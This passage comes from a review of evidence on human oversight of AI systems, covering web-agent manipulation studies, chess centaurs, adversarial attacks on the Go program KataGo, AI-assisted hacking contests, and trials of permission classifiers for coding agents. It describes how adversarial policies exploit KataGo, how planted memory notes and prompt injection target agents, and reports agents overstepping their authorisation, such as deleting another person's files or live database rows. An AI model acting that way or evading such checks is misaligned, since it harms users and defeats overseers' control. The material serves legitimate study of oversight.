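The agent involved a person at the right moments, but in nearly half of these cases the person let the manipulation through. A request for confirmation, like the permission prompts of coding agents, therefore protects the user only if the person who answers can recognise the problem. If a stopped task counts as safe, Operator alone had a perfect record on all 16 sites, and supervision could only make it worse. This measure is too harsh on the supervisors, because an agent that waits for an answer has not finished the task.

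Participants supervising the agent often ended a task when it did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. The study counted this as avoiding the manipulation. Stopping is a sensible precaution on a suspicious site, but the avoidance rates don't show that the purchase or post was never made.

Stopping tasks on a general suspicion would also explain how people could avoid more manipulations while noticing fewer. Participants said they had noticed no manipulation in 66% of the tasks they supervised, compared with 59% of those they did themselves. With roughly 176 answers under each condition, the 7-point gap could be chance, but the interviews also suggest that people noticed less when supervising. Several participants had looked only at the product the agent chose, and one said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones."

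Part of the problem was the display, which showed the agent's written plan beside its actions in the browser. Eight of the 22 participants described switching between the two, and they often missed an action because the screen had already changed. Thirteen said they had to guess why the agent had made a choice. Following the agent left participants with less attention for examining the website.

People had one clear strength, which was noticing when a result differed from what they had wanted. When a site slipped an extra item into the shopping basket, 70% of those working alone noticed and removed it. Claude 3.7, one of four models that the researchers ran in a general-purpose browser tool, mentioned the duplicate item in its reasoning but went to the checkout anyway. On the site with the ticked box, all four models left the box ticked, though two had mentioned it.

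Tang and colleagues chose the strongest agent for the supervision experiment so that people would not just be correcting an obviously weak one. This choice probably makes oversight look less useful than it would have been with the four models in the browser tool, which failed outright on several sites where Operator stopped to ask. A person who reviewed the basket before one of those models paid would have had an error to catch.

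## Contests in chess, Go and hacking

Opponents in chess or Go can react to the person supervising an AI, which the websites in that experiment could not do. Contests also produce a clear score, but the score can be hard to explain because organisers seldom control how skilled the people are, how long each side thinks or how powerful its computers are. If a person with an AI beats an AI alone, the win may be due to the person's help or to a faster computer.

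### Freestyle chess, 2005 to 2008

In freestyle chess, players may use any help they like during a game, including chess programs (engines). A person who plays with engines is called a "centaur" and has final say over every move. Some entrants let an engine play by itself, so centaurs and lone engines met in the same tournaments. The PAL Group of Abu Dhabi sponsored eight large freestyle events between 2005 and 2008.

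The teams did better overall than the lone engines in those years, according to Nickel (2014) in *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, but the engines drew many games, especially with White, the side that moves first. The teams' lead was larger in tournaments where all entrants played each other than in open events that announced pairings at short notice. Nickel, a correspondence grandmaster who has long promoted freestyle chess, takes this to mean that much of the human contribution came from preparing for a known opponent.

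Mission Control, an engine playing alone, came close enough to the title that ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* raised the possibility of it becoming the first engine-only champion, but it is not among the eight winners. Its operator blamed an earlier failure on two endgame bugs, lost connections and a bad move from its opening book, a stored list of first moves. Someone watching the games might have prevented some of these problems without being good at chess.

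Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, compared the quality of the moves instead of the results. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, he used a later engine, Stockfish 4, to judge 850 freestyle performances and 849 performances by lone engines from the same years. A performance is usually one entrant's games in one event. Regan used three measures:

- **Move matching** is the share of moves that agree with Stockfish's first choice.
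- **Raw error** is the average amount by which a move worsens the position, as Stockfish judges it.
- **Scaled error** adjusts this for the fact that players make larger errors when one side is already ahead.

Freestyle teams had 85 of the 100 best performances on move matching, compared with about 50 expected in an even contest. They had slightly fewer than half of the best performances on the two error measures.

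These results can be consistent with each other. A move that matches Stockfish's choice has no error, so if the teams generally matched Stockfish more often than the lone engines did but had the same average error, their other moves must have had larger errors on average.

Differences in thinking time could also explain this result. The lone engines' low error came mainly from test matches in which each engine had two hours for its first 40 moves, while freestyle players had 60 to 90 minutes for the game plus a few seconds per move. Stockfish, which judged the moves, rarely spent more than 20 seconds on each, less than the players had. It could have marked a good human decision as an error because it didn't look far enough ahead. Regan argues that a weaker judge can still measure the overall quality of play. That is reasonable for averages over thousands of moves, but less reassuring for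 the few moves where a person overruled an engine for a reason that a short search could miss.

### Teams against lone engines in 2014

The Freestyle Battle of 2014 allows a more direct comparison. Thirty invited players each played all the others, with 90 minutes per game plus 15 seconds per move. Before each round, each chose whether to play as a team or let an engine play automatically. After 18 of the 29 rounds, teams had outscored lone engines 53.5 to 42.5 over 96 games, with one point for a win and half a point for a draw. Nickel, who directed the tournament, gives the results by engine, shown here from the teams' side.

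| Lone engine | Games | Won | Drawn | Lost | Teams' score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 48 | 14 | 26 | 8 | 56 |
| Cryptic | 30 | 4 | 22 | 4 | 50 |
| Houdini 4 | 13 | 5 | 8 | 0 | 69 |
| Komodo | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 50 |
| All | 96 | 24 | 59 | 13 | 56 |

The teams had White in 54 of the 96 games and in 20 of their 24 wins. They scored 65% with White and 44% with Black. At those rates, they would have scored about 54% if they had played each colour equally often. For this many games, the margin of error gives a range of roughly 49% to 60%, so the lead could be due to chance.

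The teams had no lead against Cryptic, a private engine that two entrants from Abu Dhabi ran on machines with 16 or 20 processor cores. The most common machines in the tournament had four or six. This is consistent with part of the teams' advantage coming from computing power. Teams could also use several computers and several engines, and Nickel reports that entrants usually had two machines running. If a team of one person, two computers and three engines beats a single engine, the result doesn't show what the person added.

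Nine of the entrants normally played as teams and let an engine play alone only in a few games, when they had other obligations, so the choice of when to use a lone engine was not random either. Only two entrants relied on engines throughout.

Still, some of the teams' strengths do depend on people. Nickel thinks the teams were better at choosing promising long-term strategies, often from the opening, and could compare engines that disagreed. They could also study an opponent. *Portrait of Alvin Alcala* reports that the tournament's runner-up noticed that an automatically playing entrant called Akhtar had lost with a particular defence, expected it to play the same defence again and prepared an opening against it. An engine playing alone is easy to prepare for if it repeats itself, much as an attacker can reuse whatever worked against a filter that always responds in the same way. A person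 can vary the opening, but a program could also do that by picking openings at random.

People also put their teams at some disadvantage. An engine playing alone loses no time operating a computer, and it keeps calculating while the opponent thinks. Molina (2014), in *Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders*, lists five games in which a blunder clearly changed the result. In three of them, a player slipped with the mouse or entered the wrong move. An engine bug caused the fourth blunder, and in the fifth game a player lost an endgame that a database of solved positions shows to be a draw. Four more input errors gave the opponent an advantage. These input errors were rare in a tournament of 435 games, and a button to confirm each move might have prevented them.

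In round 9, Erdogan Günes missed a winning queen check. Several engines rated the move as no better than a draw, and Nickel thinks Günes trusted them too much. His opponent, who was analysing the move with the engine Komodo, saw that it was strong and said so after the game. In later tests, Houdini took 80 minutes to show the first sign that the move was good. But when someone entered the next few moves by hand, Stockfish found the winning idea in about half a minute.

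So a person can improve an engine's analysis by telling it where to look, even if the person couldn't calculate the answer alone. But the person first has to suspect that the engine has overlooked something, and Günes apparently didn't.

*Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (The Week in Chess, 2014) reports that the English player Anson Williams and his helpers won the tournament with 20.5 points out of 29, a point ahead of Alcala. Many entrants switched between playing as a team and using a lone engine, so the final standings don't show whether the teams kept their lead over the engines in the last 11 rounds.

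### As the engines improved

Three years later, in the Ultimate Challenge of 2017, a lone engine called Zor finished first and the best human-engine team came third. In *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*, a thread on a computer chess forum, Ozymandias found games that people had played as teams but that the official database did not mark as team games. Such errors don't change who won, but they affect any comparison of teams with engines based on the tournament's games.

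Correspondence chess gives people the best conditions for improving on an engine, because they have far longer to think about each move. The International Correspondence Chess Federation allows engines. In *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship*, Edwards (2023) describes how he won the federation's 32nd championship and prints the full results. The final had 17 players and 136 games, of which 119 were draws. One player lost 13 of the 17 decisive games. The other 16 players drew all but 4 of their 120 games against each other.

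Four players tied for first place with 9 points out of 16, and Edwards won on a tiebreak. An engine that drew every game would have scored 8. If it had also beaten the player who lost to 13 others, it would have finished half a point behind the champion. With so many draws, human skill had little room to show in the score.

Edwards calls it a fantasy that someone could draw against top correspondence players just by running Stockfish on a laptop, and he challenges anyone who believes it to prove it. He has a point, since no engine played alone in the final. A high rate of draws could mean that people no longer add anything, or that all the finalists add about the same amount.

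His best evidence is a game he won in 2017 against Evgeny Lobanov, then the Russian correspondence champion. Edwards had prepared a bishop move that engines rejected for days because it seemed to lose a knight. When he entered the next moves, up to a bishop sacrifice four moves later, the engines evaluated his position as winning. The same contribution would have saved Günes. Edwards had an unusual reason to look because he had written a book about that type of sacrifice.

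Other parts of his account suggest that computers matter more than he acknowledges. He blames the Russian team's poor result in the Correspondence Olympiad mainly on sanctions that kept its players from getting powerful computers. His own two servers can evaluate nearly 100 million positions a second. He also warns that players can lose by choosing their favourite openings over the ones that engines prefer. He says that in three of his draws with Black in the final, his opponents chose lines in which the computer easily found a draw.

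The chess results therefore suggest that the human advantage was real in 2005–2008, small and uncertain by 2014, and hard to detect in the final that Edwards won. The events had different rules, players and hardware, so the size of the decline is unknown. They also all tested engines against opponents who were trying to play good chess, unlike some opponents in Go.

### A weak program that beats a superhuman one

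In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, a free program, plays far better than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an attacking program to beat it.

Go programs usually learn by playing against themselves. The attacker instead played against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving to stronger ones as it began to win. It learned only from its own side of the games. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run that network on any position but could not see its internal workings, the same access as anyone who can run a copy of a program.

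The first attacker exploited the rules by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. This worked in 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, which means it chose moves without looking ahead. The researchers then added a simple rule about when KataGo may pass, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

The researchers trained a second attacker against this repaired version. The attacker won 1,007 of 1,052 games (95.7%) when KataGo ran 4,096 search steps per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. More search improved KataGo's results only slowly. With ten million steps per move, which takes over an hour even on a fast home computer, it still lost 72% of 50 games.

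The attacker loses to human amateurs, who have no chance against KataGo. It beats KataGo only because it has learned to produce one kind of position that KataGo misjudges. It leads KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures it, which decides the game.

A human can also use the method. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then played the same way without computer help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would almost always beat any opponent.

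### Would a supervisor have noticed?

A person watching KataGo could probably have prevented some of these losses. Wang and colleagues describe its blunders as mistakes that a human would avoid. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) adds that it is easy to tell a novice how to defend against the attack. A second judge is most useful when its errors differ from those of the first, and people and KataGo make very different errors in this kind of position.

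But this is an inference, because the experiments in both papers pit KataGo against its attackers without human supervision. The amateurs who beat the attacker played the whole game themselves, so they may never have built a vulnerable ring. A supervisor would have to recognise the danger in a position KataGo had already created, in time to save the group.

KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning would give the supervisor little warning. The estimate was usually over 99% for most of the game, and it often collapsed only one move before the capture. A system that triggers a request for human help when the AI is unsure would therefore do so too late. The supervisor would have to watch the whole game and overrule a program that normally judges positions far better than they do.

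It may be even harder to notice the weakness without being told about it. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo to practise and analyse games since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited either flaw before they did. Large rings are presumably uncommon in ordinary games, so few users would have had reason to think about them.

Supervision can also hurt KataGo in ordinary games, where almost any human change to its move makes the move worse. Suppose, with invented rates, that a supervisor saves half of the games that the attack would have won, but turns 2% of ordinary games from wins into losses. Supervision would then increase KataGo's wins only if more than about 4% of its opponents used the attack. A supervisor who stepped in only when a large ring appeared would do less damage, and could increase KataGo's wins even if the attack were rarer.

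### Trying to repair KataGo

Additional training did not remove KataGo's blind spot, so a supervisor might still be useful. KataGo's developer began adding ring positions to its training games in December 2022, and the original attacker soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained their attacker further against the improved KataGo, and the attacker won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 search steps.

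Tseng and colleagues tested three defences more thoroughly. One was the continued training on ring positions. Another was nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a way to win and KataGo then learned to stop it. The table shows how new attackers did against KataGo after each kind of training.

| KataGo's training | Attack | KataGo's search steps per move | Attacker's wins (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
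| Ring positions, to December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65 |
| Ring positions, to December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91 |
| Ring positions, to May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring | 512 | 81 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring | 65,536 | 42 |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, and the rules then forbid it from recapturing. The attacker that won 81% of its games used less than 5% of the computing power that went into training its opponent.

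The third defence replaced KataGo's neural network with a newer type, a vision transformer. The resulting program played at a professional level but also lost to ring attacks. Tseng and colleagues therefore suspect that the weakness comes from self-play training, in which a program faces only opponents that play the way it does.

Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring, with a different size or different stones inside it. To a person the differences are subtle and don't make the defence any harder, but KataGo had to learn each variation separately. Someone who has understood one ring attack can probably recognise the next, which is the strongest reason in the Go research to think that a human supervisor would add something that more training did not.

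A simple program might recognise it as well. The rule about passing stopped the first attack completely, and it seems possible to write a check for large rings that surround enemy stones. That check would not have caught the gift attack, though a person might at least have found the gift strange. A fair test of supervision would therefore use attacks that neither the person nor the program had seen before.

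### Hacking contests

In a "capture the flag" contest, teams break into deliberately vulnerable systems or solve other security puzzles. Each solution reveals a hidden piece of text, the flag, which earns points. In the contests described below, the AI is on the attacking side, and the organisers set the challenges in advance, so teams race one another but face no defender who reacts to them. The results show how well people and AI find weaknesses together, but provide little evidence of whether a supervisor protects an AI from attack.

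In November 2025, the training company Hack The Box ran a contest called NeuroGrid, with 36 challenges over 72 hours. Its March 2026 report, *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, compares 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 human-only teams. Of the AI teams, 87 (about 73%) solved at least one challenge, compared with 441 (46%) of the human teams. Hack The Box's August 2026 report, *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team*, repeats the main results and adds figures from other contests.

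The AI teams solved more challenges, and faster, but the two advantages changed in opposite directions as the teams got better. The table shows the AI teams' result divided by the human teams', so 2 would mean twice as many challenges solved or twice the speed.

| Teams compared | Challenges solved | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| Top 10% of each group | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Top 5% of each group | 1.7 | 4.1 |

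The shrinking advantage in the middle column is partly unavoidable, because strong human teams already solved much of the contest, which limits how far anyone can outscore them. Speed has no such limit, but Hack The Box measured it only among teams that solved the challenge in question, so teams that worked quickly and failed aren't counted.

The figure of 3.2 also depends on Hack The Box's method, which was to calculate the ratio for each challenge separately and then average the ratios. A challenge that very few human teams solved can produce a very large ratio, and it counts as much as any other. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, the AI teams solved 27% of the challenges and the human teams 16%, a ratio of 1.7. Including the teams that solved nothing raises the ratio to about 2.7.

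AI helped least on forensics, with a ratio of 1.68, and most on secure coding, with 5.15. By difficulty, its advantage peaked at 3.89 on medium challenges and fell to 2.97 on hard ones. There were three challenges that no AI team solved. The best human team solved all 36, and the best AI team solved 32. But eight times as many human teams competed, which gave them more chances at a top score, so the gap between the best teams is weaker evidence of AI's limits than it may seem.

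None of these figures measures a gain over AI alone. Hack The Box had only two groups, and it describes the AI teams as working "with human-in-the-loop oversight". The ratios therefore show how much AI helps people, or possibly how much stronger the people using AI were to begin with.

The amount of human involvement also varied within the AI group. *Neurogrid CTF* (0ca, 2025) describes an entry that came fifth with 38 of 45 flags (some challenges had more than one). Its owner solved nothing by hand, but started the agents, watched for when they stopped and encouraged them to try something new when they gave up. 0ca calls NeuroGrid an "AI-only" contest with autonomous agents, which is hard to reconcile with the description of the same group as human-in-the-loop teams.

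That entry came closest to an AI working alone, and it beat nearly all the other AI teams. The owner mainly contributed persistence, which a short program could probably supply. It is unclear whether the four entries that finished higher had more human help, better agents or more computing power.

By 2026, human and AI work had become harder to tell apart. In Hack The Box's contest for company security teams that year, 54 teams, including 17 of the top 25, registered accounts for AI agents. The agent accounts earned only 4.6% of the points, but that share may understate AI's role, since people can use an agent's work and submit the flag from their own account.

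Teams submitted half of all recorded solutions in the first 13.8 hours of the 2026 contest, compared with 26.1 hours in 2024. The number of teams that solved every challenge rose from 2 to 15. Pogorelec (2026), in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, points out that the challenges, entrants, preparation and tools all changed over those years, and that the data cannot separate the effects of these changes.

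Hack The Box, which sells training for security staff, concludes that neither contest supports removing human oversight, but neither supports keeping it either, because the same agents weren't compared with and without a person. The company could test whether oversight helps by entering identical agents twice, once with an expert who can redirect them and once with a program that restarts them whenever they stop.

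## Trials and usage records of people approving software agents' actions

Anthropic tested people and an automatic checker on the same dangerous commands. This trial came closer than the hacking contests to measuring what a person adds. In August 2026, the company made the checker the default reviewer in Claude Code, citing the trial as one reason.

### Permission prompts and the automatic check

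In Claude Code's manual mode, a developer may have to approve or reject dozens or hundreds of the agent's proposed actions a day. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* warns of approval fatigue, in which people who approve many actions stop paying close attention to them.

Many users turn off some or all of the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips prompts entirely. According to *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), a sizable minority of OpenAI's own staff had allowed every command that starts with "python", which lets an agent do almost anything a program can do.

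In auto mode, a language model takes over the job of approving actions:

1. The agent can read files and edit those inside the project without review.
2. Other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier. Its quick first pass answers only yes or no, and leans towards blocking.
3. If the first pass flags an action, a second pass reasons about it at more length and clears most of the false alarms.
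4. If the second pass also blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way, or asks the user.

The classifier that approves actions receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the web pages and files the agent has read. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence its decisions, and an attacker's hidden text doesn't reach it directly. A separate program scans what the agent reads for hidden instructions.

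OpenAI's Codex has a similar automatic reviewer, which leaves very few decisions to people. In a typical set of 10,000 actions that Trębacz and colleagues describe, 9,280 ran inside a restricted area of the computer and 720 needed approval. The reviewer denied seven of the 720. The agent found another way in four of those cases and asked the user in the other three, so the user was interrupted three times instead of 720. OpenAI measured how many dangerous actions its reviewer stops, but not how many a person would have stopped.

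### The trial with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Approving it had no effect, because only the text had changed. The classifier then judged the same commands.

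The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%). The classifier stopped 937 (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved, but allowed 6 that the testers stopped. The other figures in this table follow from these by subtraction.

| | Classifier stopped it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

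Requiring approval from both a person and the classifier would have stopped 89.6% of the dangerous commands (943), compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone.

The testers caught about 15% of the commands that the classifier caught but only 5% of those it missed, so their errors were correlated with the classifier's. If the errors had been independent, the testers would have caught about 16 of the classifier's 116 misses instead of 6. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large, but one or two commands could explain it if the trial reused a small set of commands many times.

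The correlation between the testers' errors and the classifier's was only about 0.09, but at 0.14 the testers would have caught nothing that the classifier missed. Their low catch rate mattered more than this correlation. Even if their errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have added only 1.5 points. A reviewer who caught 60% of the classifier's misses, like the one in the model of veto-only review, would have added 6.6 points.

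The extra protection would also take a lot of work. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a figure invented for illustration. At the testers' rates, people would have to answer about 175,000 prompts to stop one dangerous command that the classifier would have allowed.

These figures hold only if the reviewer can veto commands but can't override the classifier's blocks. The testers approved 85% of the commands that the classifier would have stopped, so a reviewer who could override it and behaved the same way would have let most of those commands run. People would probably take more care with a command they knew the classifier had blocked, but the trial didn't test this.

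The share of dangerous commands the testers stopped also fell during a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue, but people who got through more than 50 prompts may have been quicker and less careful from the start. Fatigue also can't explain why the testers' rate was so low to begin with. Even early on, it was lower than that of Turan's simulated reviewer, which never fell below 20% despite its steep decline.

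The published results don't include the number of harmless commands the testers refused. According to Anthropic, an earlier version of the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by the company's staff.

### What the usage records add

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, and Anthropic suggests that many click by reflex. The approval rate alone is weak evidence for this, because most requests are probably safe and a careful reviewer would approve those too. OpenAI's automatic reviewer, which isn't subject to fatigue, approves about 99% of requests.

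The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before it starts work. They clearly pay attention to plans. But a user may reject a plan because it is too complicated or solves the wrong problem, so the 39% doesn't measure how well people would spot an attack.

Anthropic also compared harm in real manual and auto-mode sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged auto-mode sessions.

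These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so the difference could come from the flagging. Suppose, hypothetically, that each mode had 10,000 sessions, 20 of them harmful, and the system flagged every harmful one. If it flagged 317 manual sessions and 833 automatic ones in total, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though both modes were equally safe.

Users also chose their mode at that time, so the two groups may have had different habits and tasks. Because many users had rules that let commands run without a prompt, some of the harm in manual mode may have involved no human decision.

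### How far to trust the company's comparison

Anthropic designed the trial and published the results, and it sells Claude Code, which auto mode makes more useful for long tasks. That is a reason to want replication, though the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too wide to be explained by small choices in the analysis.

A more important limitation is that the testers weren't working in their own codebases. A developer whose own files are at risk has more reason to read a command and knows more about what it would destroy. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual.

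The dangerous commands were also unusual because they didn't arise from the agent's work, whereas real mistakes often look like reasonable steps towards the user's goal. Anthropic tested the earlier classifier on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, and it missed about nine (17%). The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so people had stopped some of them, possibly including some the classifier missed. The company called a switch from careful manual approval to auto mode "arguably a regression".

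The trial also provides little evidence about prompt injection. In the Trajectory Labs tests described earlier, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's three newest models in auto mode, but no person reviewed the same attacks. A human reviewer would have had almost nothing to stop, since fewer than one attack in 1,000 succeeded even with auto mode off.

Simon Willison (2026), on his weblog, agrees that auto mode is better than constant prompts but notes that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He also asks for independent confirmation of the injection results and doubts that any version could stop a malicious software package disguised as a normal step in running tests. A person at a prompt might well approve that step too. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that an outside researcher later got attacks past auto mode in a few very small tests.

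### Do other studies find the same inattention?

Developers' own accounts suggest that the testers weren't unusual. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was 61%. A developer who reviews code carefully can therefore still miss a dangerous command, whose effects may never appear in the code.

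*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions through automatically. In 31, the approval prompt showed a command without making its effect on the files clear. The study covers only cases where something went wrong, so it can't show how often people prevented damage.

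*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports the experiment most similar to Anthropic's trial. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. One group had to allow or refuse every action. For another group, a language model allowed 8 actions and left the other 10 for the participant to decide.

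The model referred all seven excessive actions and three necessary ones for approval. If it had refused all ten instead, it would have stopped every excessive action but also those three necessary ones. The table compares this calculated result with what people did, as percentages.

| Arrangement | Overreach stopped | Necessary actions completed |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, refusing whatever it would refer | 100 | 73 |
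| Person decides on what the model refers | 54 | 97 |
| Person decides on everything | 60 | 94 |

This comes close to measuring what people add to the same AI, and it matches the model in which a reviewer has the final say. On average, each person let through 3.2 excessive actions and about 2.7 necessary ones that would otherwise have been blocked. Whether that was an improvement depends on how harmful the excessive actions were. Most participants let the assistant phone the airport, which does little harm, but 43% of those in the group with the model also let it read private messages.

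Yan's participants stopped a far larger share than the 13.6% stopped in Anthropic's trial. They saw plain descriptions instead of commands, and more than a third of the actions were excessive, so they had good reason to stay alert. Yan's study had no outside attacker.

### What the user knows and the classifier doesn't

Independent tests of the classifiers produced worse results than the company's trial. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, stress-tested Claude Code's auto mode on ambiguous requests, and it approved most of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, later used the same tasks to test three products. Claude Code's classifier approved 13 of 24 unauthorised actions (54%), Qwen Code's approved 28 of 35 (80%) and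 Codex's approved 78 of 84 (93%). Claude Code's classifier also blocked 19 of 52 legitimate actions.

In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files but didn't say whose. The agent tried to delete another person's files, and the classifier approved the deletion. Of the 143 actions that went too far, 132 broke a rule that was not in the user's request or in anything the agent had seen.

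A user who knew the rule could have stopped these actions, provided the approval prompt showed whose files they were. Knowing the rule is an advantage over the classifier, but the user can also state it before the agent starts. When Yang and colleagues added one sentence stating the limits, Claude Code's classifier missed 8% of the same actions, down from 67% in a repeat of the original test. In 384 fresh runs with the limits stated, the agents proposed no actions outside them. The study had no human reviewers, so it doesn't show how many of the original actions people would have caught.

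### Reviewers who caught everything

Human reviewers did much better in a study of an agent's memory. Some agents keep written notes of what they have learned and consult them in later tasks, so an attacker who plants a false note can influence everything the agent does afterwards. In *VERIFICAGENT*, Nguyen, Desai and colleagues (2025) tested a defence for an agent that uses office software. Automated filters screen new notes, and people then check them before the agent uses them.

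The researchers made 60 attempts to plant a harmful rule, such as one telling the agent never to ask permission before deleting old versions of files. The filters stopped 47. Human reviewers found and removed the other 13, which raised the share of attacks stopped from 78% to 100%, a gain of 22 points over AI alone. The gain in Anthropic's trial was 0.6 points.

The paper calls the people in this test only "human reviewers" and doesn't say who they were, how many there were or whether they knew about the planted notes. If they came from the research team, they would have known what to look for. Elsewhere the paper describes the checking as work for experts who get suggestions from an AI tool.

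The sample was also small, so even a perfect score on 13 cases is compatible with a true catch rate as low as about 75%. The planted rules were blatant, with instructions to trust all external links or share administrators' passwords. A modern classifier might have caught all 13 as well, but the researchers didn't compare the reviewers with one.

Nguyen and colleagues don't report how many good notes the reviewers removed in the attack test. In separate tests without attacks, the agents generally completed more tasks after experts had corrected their notes. One agent's success rate on PowerPoint tasks rose from 47% to about 52%, which is only about two more tasks out of 36, but there is no sign that the review made the agent worse.

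### Fewer decisions or clearer ones?

The memory reviewers may have done better because they made fewer decisions and each one mattered more. A note affects every later task, while most commands matter little. The fall in the catch rate from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's trial also suggests that the number of decisions matters. But the testers caught only 17% even early in their sessions, so fewer prompts alone would not have brought them close to the memory reviewers' 13 out of 13.

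The memory reviewers also worked quickly. In a separate timing test, experienced annotators using a tool that highlighted suspicious phrases checked 50 notes in about seven minutes, or about eight seconds each. But they had set out to look for errors, while the testers answering permission prompts were trying to get some coding done. The reviewers also read rules in plain English, where harmful rules are easy to recognize.

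In Yan's experiment, showing people fewer prompts didn't make them stricter. People who saw only the 10 actions that the model referred to them approved 46% of the excessive ones, while people who saw all 18 actions approved 40%. But 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so this result doesn't rule out a benefit from fewer prompts over a long working day.

Better information seems to help more. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to make 12 approval decisions each. Half the requests were malicious, and many looked harmless on their own. For example, an agent asked to send an approved auditor a report that it had filled with data the user had said not to share. Each volunteer saw one of four displays.

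| What the display showed | Unsafe requests approved (%) | Harmless requests approved (%) | Median time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0 | 91.7 | 16 |
| The action's exact details | 43.3 | 90.0 | 23 |
| Details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5 | 87.5 | 39 |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2 | 85.8 | 33 |

People stopped 45% of attacks with the simplest display and 76% with the best, although everyone made the same number of decisions. Most of the improvement came from adding information. The difference between the last two displays could be due to chance.

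Volunteers also refused more harmless requests as the displays improved. If only 1% of requests were malicious and volunteers behaved the same way, they would refuse about 18 harmless requests for each attack they stopped, with either the simplest or the best display. People would probably be less alert if attacks were that rare.

The best display also depends on software that tracks where each file's contents came from. When this software blocked actions on its own, one agent did something harmful in 6 of 120 runs, down from 52. But if the software misses a violation, the display won't show it, and the person will probably miss it too. A clearer display can also mislead people. Three user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people missed errors in long records of an agent's work, and that a new display made them more confident, especially when they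 were wrong.

Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. It didn't test whether people review these changes better than ordinary commands, and the survey by Wu and colleagues gives mixed evidence. In the survey, 21% of developers said they often approved requests to read passwords and other sensitive files without close review, the lowest share for any type of action, compared with 36% for internet access and connected tools. But developers who worked on safety-critical systems, where a failure could injure someone, reported approving six of the seven types of action without close review more often than other developers.

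## Incidents and professional practice in air defence and cyber security

Air-defence crews and security staff supervise automated systems whose mistakes can kill people or shut down an organisation's computers. Much of the evidence about their work comes from incidents, which show that something can happen but not how often. Incidents also lack a comparison group, since nobody can rerun the same event without the operator.

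When a crew shoots down a friendly aircraft, officials investigate and publish findings, but there may be no record when a crew recognises a false alarm and holds its fire. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) mentions close calls in the 1991 Gulf War, when American Patriot missile crews nearly fired on friendly aircraft, but the reports are anecdotal.

Two well-known air-defence cases, from 1983 and 2003, involved automated systems that followed rules written by engineers. Modern AI learns from data and makes different mistakes, so these cases are better evidence about human operators than about the AI systems used today.

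### A false missile warning in 1983

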